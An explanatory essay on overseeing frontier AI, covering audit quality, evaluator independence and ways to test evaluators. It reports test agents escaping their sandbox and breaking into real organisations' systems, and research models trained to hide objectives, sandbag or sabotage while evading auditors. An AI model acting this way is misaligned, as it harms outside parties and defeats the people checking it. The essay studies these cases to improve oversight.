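# Who Should Oversee Frontier AI: Competence, Merit, Independence and Position as Qualifications

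## What oversight of frontier AI involves and who carries it out

Overseeing frontier AI means setting requirements for the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, checking what those companies do, and stopping them where necessary. A model is a program that gets its abilities from training on very large amounts of data. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and the companies that make them, OpenAI and Anthropic, are among the main frontier developers, along with Google and Meta. Governments and researchers worry that someone could use a model to break into a bank's computers or make a biological weapon. They also worry that a model working by itself on a long task could do damage nobody asked for.

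Much of the argument about oversight is over who should do it. An engineer who has tested models for years can find dangers that a minister would miss, but voters didn't choose her and can't remove her. The developer's own staff probably know the model better than either, but their employer loses money if they recommend a delay. Oversight involves several jobs, and the right person for each depends a good deal on what the job is.

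### Five functions

1. Setting standards: saying what a developer must do, and how much risk is too much.
2. Gathering evidence: testing the model, reading the company's records, talking to its staff.
3. Judging the evidence: working out whether the model and the company meet the standard.
4. Deciding whether the company may train or release the model, perhaps with conditions.
5. Enforcing the decision, through fines, court orders or a shutdown.

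The first three roughly follow the steps that *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) used to compare audits in nine high-risk fields, most of them American. An audit assesses a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard, using evidence the auditor has checked. In civil aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. Public bodies tended to do more where the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could get hurt. These conditions all seem to apply to frontier AI, and the paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical model tests, while private firms handle much of the rest under public supervision.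 The paper did not measure how well any of the nine arrangements worked, so it is good evidence that different bodies can carry out different functions, but weaker evidence about which body should carry out each one.

### One release, from standards to enforcement

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco finishes training a model in December 2026 and wants to sell access to it from mid-January.

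Companies mostly set the standards themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, according to the lawyer Tam in *United States*. State law also defines a catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage through a cyberattack or an autonomous system, as reported in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Within those limits, the company chooses the tests and the result that would make it hold the model back. In November, the state government proposed that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*,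 2026). The legislature has not yet acted on the proposal.

The company then gathers evidence about the model. Its safety team tests the model first, and the company may then give it to outside evaluators, meaning people or organisations that test models or a developer's safeguards. Some evaluators are nonprofits, such as METR in California. Others belong to governments, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's institute, now named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release, as reported in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Those agreements were voluntary, and the company in this example could decline to sign one. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030,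 but legislators dropped that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly.

Evaluators also need more than ordinary access to a model, and enough time to test it. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute asked for a version of the model without its training to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and regular conversations with the company's own experts. Without these, a tester may learn only that the model refuses, and not what it could do for someone who got past the refusal. The institute's lightest round of automated tests takes one to two weeks from start to report, and its most thorough work, in which specialists probe the model by hand, can take several weeks. If a company hands over its model ten days before launch, the institute will have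 time only for the lightest tests.

An evaluator might find that a model can break into a corporate network with only a little help from its user. The evaluator can offer an opinion on whether the model is too dangerous to sell, but the company's staff judge whether the finding crosses a threshold in the company's own framework. Evaluators are also reluctant to vouch for a model. The AI Security Institute's early view was that the science was "too nascent" for outside tests to work as safety certificates, and the difficulty persists. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that developers and evaluators alike said current methods fall far short of ensuring that AI systems always behave as people intend. One of them, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research, doubted that results reveal much beyond the particular settings of a test.

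The company's executives decide whether to release a model, and its board can overrule them. NPR describes a cycle of testing and fixing that ends when the developer reaches a decision. The company also decides, earlier, whether to train the model at all.

Outside enforcement comes late. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat. Ordinary reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the Legislature made the Attorney General responsible for seeking civil penalties from companies that break the Act. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a suit against OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit came about four months after the best-known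 incident. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing Turkey's Anadolu Agency, says that California officials cannot currently order an immediate shutdown of a model. The November proposals would give them that authority.

### Advice and the power to stop

Go back to the evaluator with the worrying result, and suppose it recommends a delay of three months. The company can agree. It can also thank the evaluator and launch in January anyway, and then the evaluator has little left to do except publish its findings, if its contract allows that, or turn down the next job. The evaluator has given advice. A body has power to stop a release only if its decision binds the company whether or not the company agrees, and no outside body in this example has been able to point to a frontier AI law that gives it such power. (European regulators have more formal authority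 than this, under the EU's AI Act.)

Miranda Bogen, founder of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, has made much the same complaint about outside testers. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her argument that they "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She seems right, although advice can still matter a lot. An executive who launches a model despite a written warning may later have to explain the warning to a judge. Officials with the power to stop a model would also still need advice on when to use it.

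The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill now before a committee of the House of Representatives, would give a government overseer real stopping power. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

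### What might qualify an overseer

Five candidate qualifications come up again and again in this debate, and people often mix them up.

Competence is the ability to do a given oversight task reliably. It is a minimum standard specific to each task, so a team that is competent to test a model's hacking skills may be very bad at drafting a rule. Merit means selecting the most able candidate by demonstrated ability. Suppose six firms apply to test a model for biological risks. If all six can do the work reliably, they all meet the standard of competence, and merit is a basis for choosing among them. If none of them can, selecting on merit alone would still pick an unfit firm.

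Independence is freedom from interests and pressures that would change what an overseer looks for, finds or reports. Accountability is a duty to explain decisions to someone who can correct, punish or remove the overseer. Both protect against a bad overseer, which is probably why people confuse them, but an overseer can have one without the other. A researcher with a private fortune and no boss may be entirely independent, but nobody can do much about it if he is careless. A safety manager at a developer is accountable to the chief executive but not independent of them.

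Position means wealth, ownership, public office or reputation, as distinct from ability at the task. A founder who controls most of a company's votes could halt a release even if they couldn't understand a test report.

An overseer also cannot do its job without capacity, meaning enough staff and money, and access to information, though these are not really qualifications. Stein and colleagues treat both as separate from competence, by which they mean the expertise of the staff. Six excellent testers cannot examine five developers at once, or even one developer that refuses to show them the model.

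### Why the question became pressing in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident during an evaluation of its own models. The company was testing the hacking ability of agents, which are models that use software tools to act by themselves over many steps. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and published its own findings alongside theirs on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly. About 1,200 had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*). OpenAI had not released the model,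 so a check at release would have come too late. The AI Kill Switch Act might also have missed the case, since it covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents within structured testing.

Anthropic then went through more than 141,000 of its own test runs, Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* for the Associated Press. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest case dated from April, and two of the three organisations told Anthropic that they had not noticed anything. The evidence had been in Anthropic's files for up to three months, apparently without anyone looking at it.

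Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. At the end of September, executives of six companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, NPR reported. These commitments are voluntary. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and which risks they investigate. In most cases the companies also choose the outsiders.

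Governments have begun to take some of that choice away from them. On 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California enacted a law on independent verification organizations, its term for bodies that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. A companion law sets up a register of AI auditors. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. When a state keeps a register, an official has to decide who goes on it and will need reasons for rejecting applicants.

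The federal government has moved more slowly. As of 2 December, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That could change, because Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The White House may not always need a new law. Beside Chan's story, PBS ran a headline about Anthropic disabling a new model after a White House security directive, which suggests that the federal government can sometimes get a model withdrawn, at least when the company cooperates.

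| Overseer | Functions now, in the United States unless stated | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff and executives | Write the safety framework, run tests, judge results, decide on release | Yes |
| Company boards and controlling owners | Supervise the executives and can overrule them | Yes, through control of the company |
| Outside evaluators, such as METR | Gather evidence and give opinions on it | No |
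| Government testing institutes, British and American | Gather evidence and advise companies and governments | No |
| Auditors under California's 2026 laws | Little yet, while the state puts the laws into effect | No |
| California's government | Requires published frameworks and incident reports, seeks penalties in court | No immediate shutdown power |
| Federal government | Agrees voluntary commitments with companies | No frontier AI statute, though a directive has preceded one withdrawal |

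## How competence, access and independence combine in an audit

Much of the accounting research on audit quality still starts from a definition by Linda DeAngelo. In *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), she defined it as the "market-assessed joint probability" that an auditor will discover a breach in a client's accounting system and also report it. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, lists this as one of the field's two most cited definitions. "Market-assessed" refers to what investors believe about the auditor, since they can't watch the audit happen. The calculations below use the true probabilities instead.

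The chance that two things both happen equals the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. So, writing Q for quality:

Q = P(discover) × P(report | discover)

The vertical bar means "given". Both probabilities assume there is a breach to find. For a frontier developer, a breach could be a safeguard the company promised but never installed, or a model that can do something the company claims it can't.

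Detzen and Gold (2019), in *A Review of the Academic Literature*, link discovering a breach to the auditor's competence and reporting it to the auditor's independence. DeAngelo's definition has no separate term for access, but access affects whether the auditor discovers a breach. If half of all breaches leave traces only in records that the company withholds, even the best auditors can't discover more than half of them.

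Audit quality is the probability of finding a breach multiplied by the probability of reporting it, so a high value for one can't make up for a very low value for the other. Quality is zero if a team finds every breach but reports none, or if it would report any breach but can't find one. An outsider would have trouble telling these teams apart because both issue clean reports.

Independence probably affects whether an auditor finds a problem, as competence does, and also whether the auditor reports it. An auditor who doesn't want to upset a client may stop looking and so have nothing to report. Similarly, research covered in Detzen and Gold's review found that more sceptical auditors carry out extra checks and are also more willing to confront the client.

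### Why DeAngelo expected large firms to do better

Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, set out DeAngelo's reasoning. An auditor bids low to win a new client, loses money in the first year while learning how the business works, and earns it back through later fees. The client can then threaten to take those later fees elsewhere. But an auditor who gives in and is caught may lose other clients too, so a firm with hundreds of clients has far more to lose than a firm with three. DeAngelo treated this potential loss as a "collateral bond" against cheating.

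Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much as they learn about a client, and that the connection between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a breach was "very vague". The idea that a bad audit hurts an auditor's other clients has better support. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) describes how the share prices of other companies audited by Arthur Andersen fell after the collapse of Enron, the energy company whose accounts Andersen had approved. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that, among companies in possible financial trouble, auditors were more likely to issue warnings about their larger clients. This fits a concern for reputation better than a fear of losing big fees.

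The bond is probably weak in frontier AI. An evaluator that specialises in the most capable models has only a handful of large developers to work for, so losing one would hurt it a lot, and it has few other clients to lose.

### A worked example

Suppose three teams could audit the same developer. All the numbers here are invented.

| Team | Chance of discovering a breach | Chance of reporting it once found | Q |
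|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with ties to the company | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Less skilled but independent | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Skilled and independent | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

Out of 100 breaches, the experts with ties find 80 and report 40. The independent team finds only 50 but reports 47 or 48 of them, so it reports slightly more breaches despite being much worse at testing.

Suppose each team spends money on improving what it already does well. Even if the experts became perfect testers, they would reach only 0.50, because they would still suppress half of what they found. The independent team would also stop at 0.50, even if it became perfectly honest. Cutting the experts' ties would bring them to 0.76, and so would training the independent team to the experts' standard.

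This doesn't prove that independence matters more than skill. If the experts reported 70% of their findings instead of half, they would score 0.56 and comfortably beat the independent team. Choosing between actual teams would require real estimates, which is why the experiments on auditors' pay and the tests of auditors' skill, covered later, matter. Independence also comes in degrees. Srivastava uses the term "independence risk" for the risk that threats to an auditor's independence will, despite any safeguards, compromise the auditor's ability to make unbiased decisions.

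### Using two teams

A regulator that can't find a team that is both skilled and independent might hire the experts with ties and the less skilled independent team, and have them work separately. The experts fail to report a breach 60% of the time, and the independent team fails 52.5% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both fail in 0.60 × 0.525 = 31.5% of cases, so at least one team reports the breach in the other 68.5%. That is much better than either team alone, though still worse than one team with both qualities.

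This result depends heavily on the assumption that the two teams' failures are unrelated. Suppose that in one case out of five the breach leaves no trace in the files the company hands over, and that both teams get the same files. The experts find every breach that the files do show, so their overall discovery rate is still 0.80, and the independent team's overall rate is also unchanged. But both teams miss the same fifth of cases, and the chance that at least one reports a breach drops to about 0.64. Shared methods have a similar effect. If both teams run the same set of hacking tests, a model that can hide its ability from those tests will get past both teams. In the worst case, the experts report only breaches that the independent team also reports, and the chance of a report stays at 0.475 with or without them.

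If the experts instead passed everything they found to the independent team, the two teams together would discover 90% of breaches (assuming again that their misses are unrelated) and report 95% of those, for a quality of 0.855. But experts who keep quiet in public to protect the company may also keep quiet with the independent team.

An AI company's own safety staff and an outside evaluator are a bit like these two teams. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argues that internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems, while outside assessors can offer "methodological independence" and specialised expertise. It concludes that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it. That seems right but incomplete, because outsiders add the most when they use methods and evidence that the company didn't pick. In practice they often depend on the company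 for both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four levels of assurance, and at the lower levels auditors rely more on information from the company. It considers the lowest level the peak of current practice. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two.

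### False alarms

DeAngelo's definition covers breaches that an auditor catches or misses, but an auditor can also report a breach that doesn't exist. Simunic and Stein left such false alarms out of their model, reasoning that an auditor who sees false signs of an error will keep testing until further evidence shows there is none. That may be a fair simplification for company accounts, but an evaluator with ten days before a launch often can't keep testing.

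Take the skilled and independent team, with a quality of 0.76, and suppose that it raises a false alarm in 5% of clean cases. Suppose too that 1 assessment in 20 hides a real breach. Over 2,000 assessments (far more than anyone will run soon, but it keeps the numbers whole), the results would be:

| | Real breach | No breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 76 | 95 | 171 |
| No alarm | 24 | 1,805 | 1,829 |
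| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Only 76 of the 171 alarms, or about 44%, are real. The team is good, but clean cases are so common that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than real ones. A clean report is more informative, as it lowers the estimated chance of a breach from 5% to about 1.3%.

An overseer with power to stop releases would therefore be wrong more often than right if it acted on every alarm, but acting might still be justified. It would stop 95 releases needlessly for every 76 it stopped for good reason, so stopping is worthwhile when the average harm from letting a real breach through is more than 1.25 times the cost of a needless stop. If a needless delay costs $100 million, the expected harm from a real breach has to exceed $125 million. A catastrophe as California law defines it could cost far more than that, so even a modest chance of one would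 justify stopping a release for some breaches, though not for one as minor as a missing signature on a form.

Holding the release briefly and testing again is usually better than ignoring the alarm or banning the model. If further checks cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% without losing any real breaches, there would be 19 false alarms and 76 real ones, so 80% of alarms would be real. The further checks have to differ from the original ones, because repeating a faulty test may just repeat the false alarm. They also take time, so a power to stop a release for only three days wouldn't allow the most thorough testing.

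The share of alarms that are real also depends heavily on how common breaches are. If 1 assessment in 4 hid a breach, about 84% of alarms would be real, even with the original 5% error rate. Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for frontier AI. Company audits have a much longer record, which shows how easily such figures can be misread. In *The State of Audit Quality* (2025), Doxey, Mathews and colleagues compared the rate of material misstatements with a 5% threshold and judged the accuracy of audit opinions "extraordinarily high". Yet the head of the American audit regulator had called a 46% rate of deficiencies in inspected audits "unacceptably high". Both could be right, because inspectors look at how auditors gathered their evidence, while accuracy depends on whether the opinions were correct. In *What exactly do we mean by audit quality?* (2023), Francis calls the link between deficient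 procedures and wrong opinions "more a matter of faith than established fact".

An auditor can also be highly accurate but useless. In the invented example, someone who approved every company without opening a file would be right 95% of the time. The skilled and independent team would be right 94% of the time, because its 95 false alarms count as errors. Ranking auditors by accuracy alone would therefore place the person who opened no files above the team.

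### The ASPIRE requirements

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists six requirements for outside scrutiny of frontier AI, abbreviated as ASPIRE: access, searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind ChatGPT.)

Access, resources and expertise all raise the chance of discovery. Independence mainly raises the chance of reporting, though auditors who lack it may also stop looking, which lowers the chance of discovery. Proportionality isn't part of the formula, but it affects how high Q needs to be. A Q of 0.4 might be tolerable for an audit of a customer-service chatbot but alarming for an audit of a model that could help make a biological weapon.

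The searching attitude is the most useful addition because skill and full access don't guarantee that people will find what is there, though it is easy to assume they do. Anthropic's staff had the skill and access to spot the break-ins in the company's own test records, but apparently nobody had looked for them. An outside auditor who works down a checklist could fail in the same way.

The list is weaker than the formula in one way, because it tempts readers to count requirements and treat an evaluator that meets five out of six as nearly good enough. An evaluator that meets every requirement except access may be of very little use.

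### Who acts on the report, and who chose the standard

An audit can have a Q close to 1 and change nothing, because the formula doesn't cover who receives the auditor's report or what happens afterward. Brundage and colleagues would give the full version to the company's executives and board, and in some cases to regulators, while the public might get a summary with sensitive details removed. They note that developers can currently have substantial influence over the publication of assessments that use non-public information. An evaluator might accurately describe a serious danger in a report that only the company reads. That may meet DeAngelo's definition, but nobody outside the company can use the finding to press for a delay.

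The other gap is in the standard, because auditors can only find breaches of an existing rule. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check companies against their own safety policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. If the regulations require little, auditors will judge a company mainly by its own policy. Suppose that policy counts a model as dangerous only when it can break into a corporate network with no human help. A model that needs a little help then passes, and a skilled and independent auditor will correctly report no breach.

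Some accounting researchers prefer a broader definition of audit quality, partly for this kind of reason. *A review of archival auditing research* (DeFond and Zhang, 2014) defines higher audit quality as greater assurance that a company's financial reporting is of high quality, which requires more than following the rules. Francis complains that a pass-or-fail report treats all passing companies alike, when some have made much more aggressive choices than others within the rules. He thinks a good auditor should push back on those choices. For an AI auditor, that would mean telling the company that its threshold for dangerous hacking is too generous, and the auditor would then be helping to set the standard as well as checking it.

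## How an overseer's competence can be measured

The discovery rates in the worked example, 80% and 50%, were invented. To estimate a real discovery rate, someone has to know how many faults the model contains, and in an ordinary audit nobody does. An evaluator who reports three faults may have found all of them or a tenth of them. Regulators and clients therefore tend to rely on indirect signs of ability, such as certificates and past jobs. A more direct method is to plant a fault and see which evaluators find it.

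### Credentials and track records

A credential shows that someone once passed a course or an exam, but the field hasn't settled what the exam should test. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, a broad term for checking AI systems and reporting on whether they can be trusted. The interviewees agreed that practitioners need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each and about who should certify them.

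People can game an exam by memorising past papers, and a body that sells certificates has some reason to pass nearly everyone. Even a high mark in an honest exam is weak evidence that someone can oversee a new kind of model, because the examiners wrote their questions about models they already knew. Credentials are probably most useful as evidence of knowledge that changes slowly, such as how to conduct an interview or handle a trade secret.

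A track record is evidence of real work, but it omits failures that nobody has discovered. Until Anthropic searched its old test runs in the summer of 2026, its record of keeping models contained during tests would have looked clean. An evaluator can also improve its record by taking easy jobs or reporting many trivial faults. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose a partial remedy in which the body that approves evaluators would re-examine some of their past work, including randomly chosen jobs, high-stakes jobs and those that drew credible complaints. Random selection would stop evaluators from showing only their best work, but the review still wouldn't reveal much about how they would handle a model unlike any they had tested before.

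### Forecasting accuracy

Forecasts are harder to embellish afterward, because the forecaster commits to a number before anyone knows the answer. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives 80% to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. They can still improve their average by choosing easy questions.

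The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from nearly 300 experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did only slightly better than chance, and often worse than simple statistical rules. Experts who drew on many ideas were more accurate than those who explained everything with one big theory. Famous experts tended to do worse than obscure ones, which suggests that reputation is a poor measure of ability. In later forecasting tournaments, Tetlock found some people who were much more accurate than the rest and mostly kept their advantage from year to year. So forecasting skill seems to be real, but knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee it.

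In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI progress, concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating that progress. An overseer who made the same mistake would probably prepare tests that were too easy for the next model.

Accuracy scores are least helpful for the events that overseers worry about most. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 5%. If nothing happens, their squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.0025, so the first looks better. But if the true chance was 5%, the first forecaster would still score better 95% of the time. It is fairer to score evaluators on questions that resolve quickly, such as whether a new model will complete more than half of a set of hacking tasks. A team could make dozens of these forecasts in a year. They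 would be decent evidence of judgment about unfamiliar models, though someone can correctly predict that a model has a hidden fault without knowing how to find it.

### An experiment with a planted fault

A proficiency test supplies the missing number because the examiner already knows the fault. The best-known example in AI is the experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025).

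The fault involved reward models, which developers use during training to score another model's answers, roughly as a human rater would. Reward models have systematic biases, giving high scores to some features that don't make an answer better. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained a model to exploit those biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Part of the training was adversarial, which made the model less likely to reveal its objective when questioned. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

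Three of the four teams uncovered the model's objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) succeeded, while the team that could only send the model messages and read its replies failed.

The experiment shows that skilled outsiders can find a fault that a model's makers have deliberately hidden, at least when they can see inside the model. It doesn't prove that access matters more than skill, because only one team failed and that team may also have been the weakest. Separating the two effects would have required several teams of similar ability at each level of access. The experiment also doesn't show how often the teams would have reported a fault in a model that had none, because they examined only a faulty one.

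Nobody can rerun the experiment with the same people, because they now know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) avoided this problem by giving the task to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to finding the objective, which supports the idea that access mattered. However, the researchers had used the same task while developing the agents, so these rates may overstate the agents' ability.

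### Later contests

Two later contests included clean models, and their results could hardly have been more different.

For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI split into opposing teams. One team prepared five models, two of which would do worse on some tests than they could (known as sandbagging). The other team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three clean models, some of which had harmless oddities that looked suspicious. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, it got two right, while flipping a coin for each model would get two and a half right on average.

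In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave one Anthropic researcher five models, three of which would sabotage the company's work. He classified all five correctly within two hours. An automated agent had already produced about 2,100 test transcripts, but its summaries and scores clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. He caught the other two by reading the transcripts the agent had rated most worrying.

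The Anthropic researcher may be very good at this, as he does the same job in the company's real audits. But the gap is surely mainly because his saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, while Taylor's team faced opponents who were trying to fool them. A proficiency test score therefore means little unless you know how hard the faults were to find.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the difficulty of investigating a model can vary. The researchers built 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It succeeded in 51% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. The groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained the models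 to show them and not to confess. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 extra tools than with ordinary conversation alone. An evaluator could therefore pass a test built from the easy group and still fail badly on a model whose fault arose in another way.

Deeper access did not always help the benchmark's agent. The agent did best with tools that only sent the model many varied prompts, and worse with tools that read the model's internals. In two-thirds of the runs that offered one simple prompting tool, the agent never used it. Access is of little use to an investigator who doesn't know what to do with it, so a test of access is always partly a test of skill. Goyal and colleagues found that the value of access also depends on the job. Auditors estimating whether a model treated two groups differently gained more from extra queries and computing power than from access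 to its internals. Access to the internals was decisive when they had to detect whether a developer had substituted a false response for the model's real one. An examiner should therefore give candidates the access they would have on the job, or the results will overstate or understate their competence.

### How accredited laboratories are tested

A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water has a similar problem, because its customers can't tell whether its results are right. The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 sets out what testing laboratories must have to demonstrate their competence, including trained staff, suitable equipment and valid methods. It also calls for them to compare their results with other laboratories' where possible.

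In an interlaboratory comparison, an organiser sends portions of the same sample to many laboratories and converts each result into a z-score:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the standard deviation that the organiser has set for the test. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one above 3 or below −3 is unsatisfactory, and any other score is a warning. Suppose the accepted value is 10 micrograms of lead per litre and σ is 0.5. A laboratory that reports 11.2 gets a z-score of 2.4 and should check its equipment.

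Laboratories can cheat on a proficiency test by having their best chemist measure the sample repeatedly. A good defence is to disguise the sample as an ordinary job. Kalkar and colleagues want test cases for AI evaluators to be hidden in routine work in the same way, where feasible. They would also apply ISO/IEC 17043, which covers the competence and impartiality of organisations that run such tests, to whoever examines AI evaluators.

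AI has no well-developed way to compare evaluators yet. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Because they used different tests on different models, nobody could tell from the results which company was better at testing. An interlaboratory comparison would give every evaluator the same frozen model, the same access and the same deadline.

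The exam would also need a secret supply of faulty and clean models, trained by several methods, and the organiser would have to retire each model once its answer became known. The AI Security Institute already separates the tasks it uses to draw out a model's abilities from the tasks it scores, and examiners should separate practice faults from exam faults for the same reason.

Obtaining suitable models may be the hardest part. Outsiders can't plant a fault in a frontier model whose weights the developer keeps private. Treutlein and colleagues could use a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic cooperated, whereas AuditBench relied mainly on Llama 3.3, a weaker model whose weights anyone can download. If the developer prepares the exam, its staff know the answers and could tip off an evaluator they like. If the organiser uses open models, it may certify people who aren't ready for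 the harder job of evaluating current frontier models. I expect a sensible organiser would use both, and would let a government institute hold the answers for the models that developers prepare.

Some questions also have no known answer, such as how much a model would help a real criminal. Laboratories sometimes use the participants' consensus as the accepted value, but that would be risky for AI if the participants all used the same methods. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish between showing that someone can apply a method properly and showing that the method works. They want separate institutions to check the methods and evaluators to admit when no reliable method exists.

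An exam also has to be long enough. Suppose the two discovery rates are 50% and 80%, as before, the faults are equally hard, and finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding another.

| Exam | Chance that the 50% team passes | Chance that the 80% team fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 faults, pass mark 4 | 19% | 26% |
| 20 faults, pass mark 14 | 6% | 9% |

An exam with five faults passes nearly a fifth of weak teams and fails a quarter of good ones. Twenty faults would separate them much better, but at the pace Taylor's contest allowed (32 person-hours per model), 20 faulty models would keep four people busy for four weeks, and clean models would add to that. AI agents could at least help prepare the exam cheaply. If an agent finds a planted fault nearly every time, the fault is probably too obvious to distinguish good evaluators from mediocre ones.

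### Professional certification and the small pool of evaluators

Certification recognises an individual's competence, while accreditation recognises an organisation's. Kalkar and colleagues propose a certificate for AI evaluators, with proficiency tests and periodic renewal, and would make an organisation's approval depend on its staff being certified. They acknowledge that the criteria and institutions needed for this do not exist yet.

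One argument for certification is that a hospital or state official hiring an evaluator usually can't judge the evaluator's skill, and a certificate offers some assurance of a minimum standard. Certification also gives newcomers something definite to train for. And it lets a profession revoke the certificate of anyone who does dishonest or careless work, while excluding such people is harder when anybody can call themselves an AI auditor. ForHumanity, a charity that offers AI audit services, has argued that certified auditors should be legally liable for "false assurance of compliance", according to the AI accountability review by NTIA, a US government agency.

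NTIA also described the main objection, which is that credentials that are too strict or too concentrated could "artificially constrain the supply of evaluators". That supply is already small. Brundage and colleagues describe the field as a handful of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, plus a few government agencies. Most of the relevant experience is inside the AI companies, so very few people outside them could meet a requirement for five years' experience.

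An exam for overseers may favor people who think like those who write it. Kalkar and colleagues note that evaluators and developers' staff often move in the same social circles and have similar views about which risks matter. If they set the requirements for certification, a biosecurity specialist who has never worked at an AI company might fail for not knowing their jargon.

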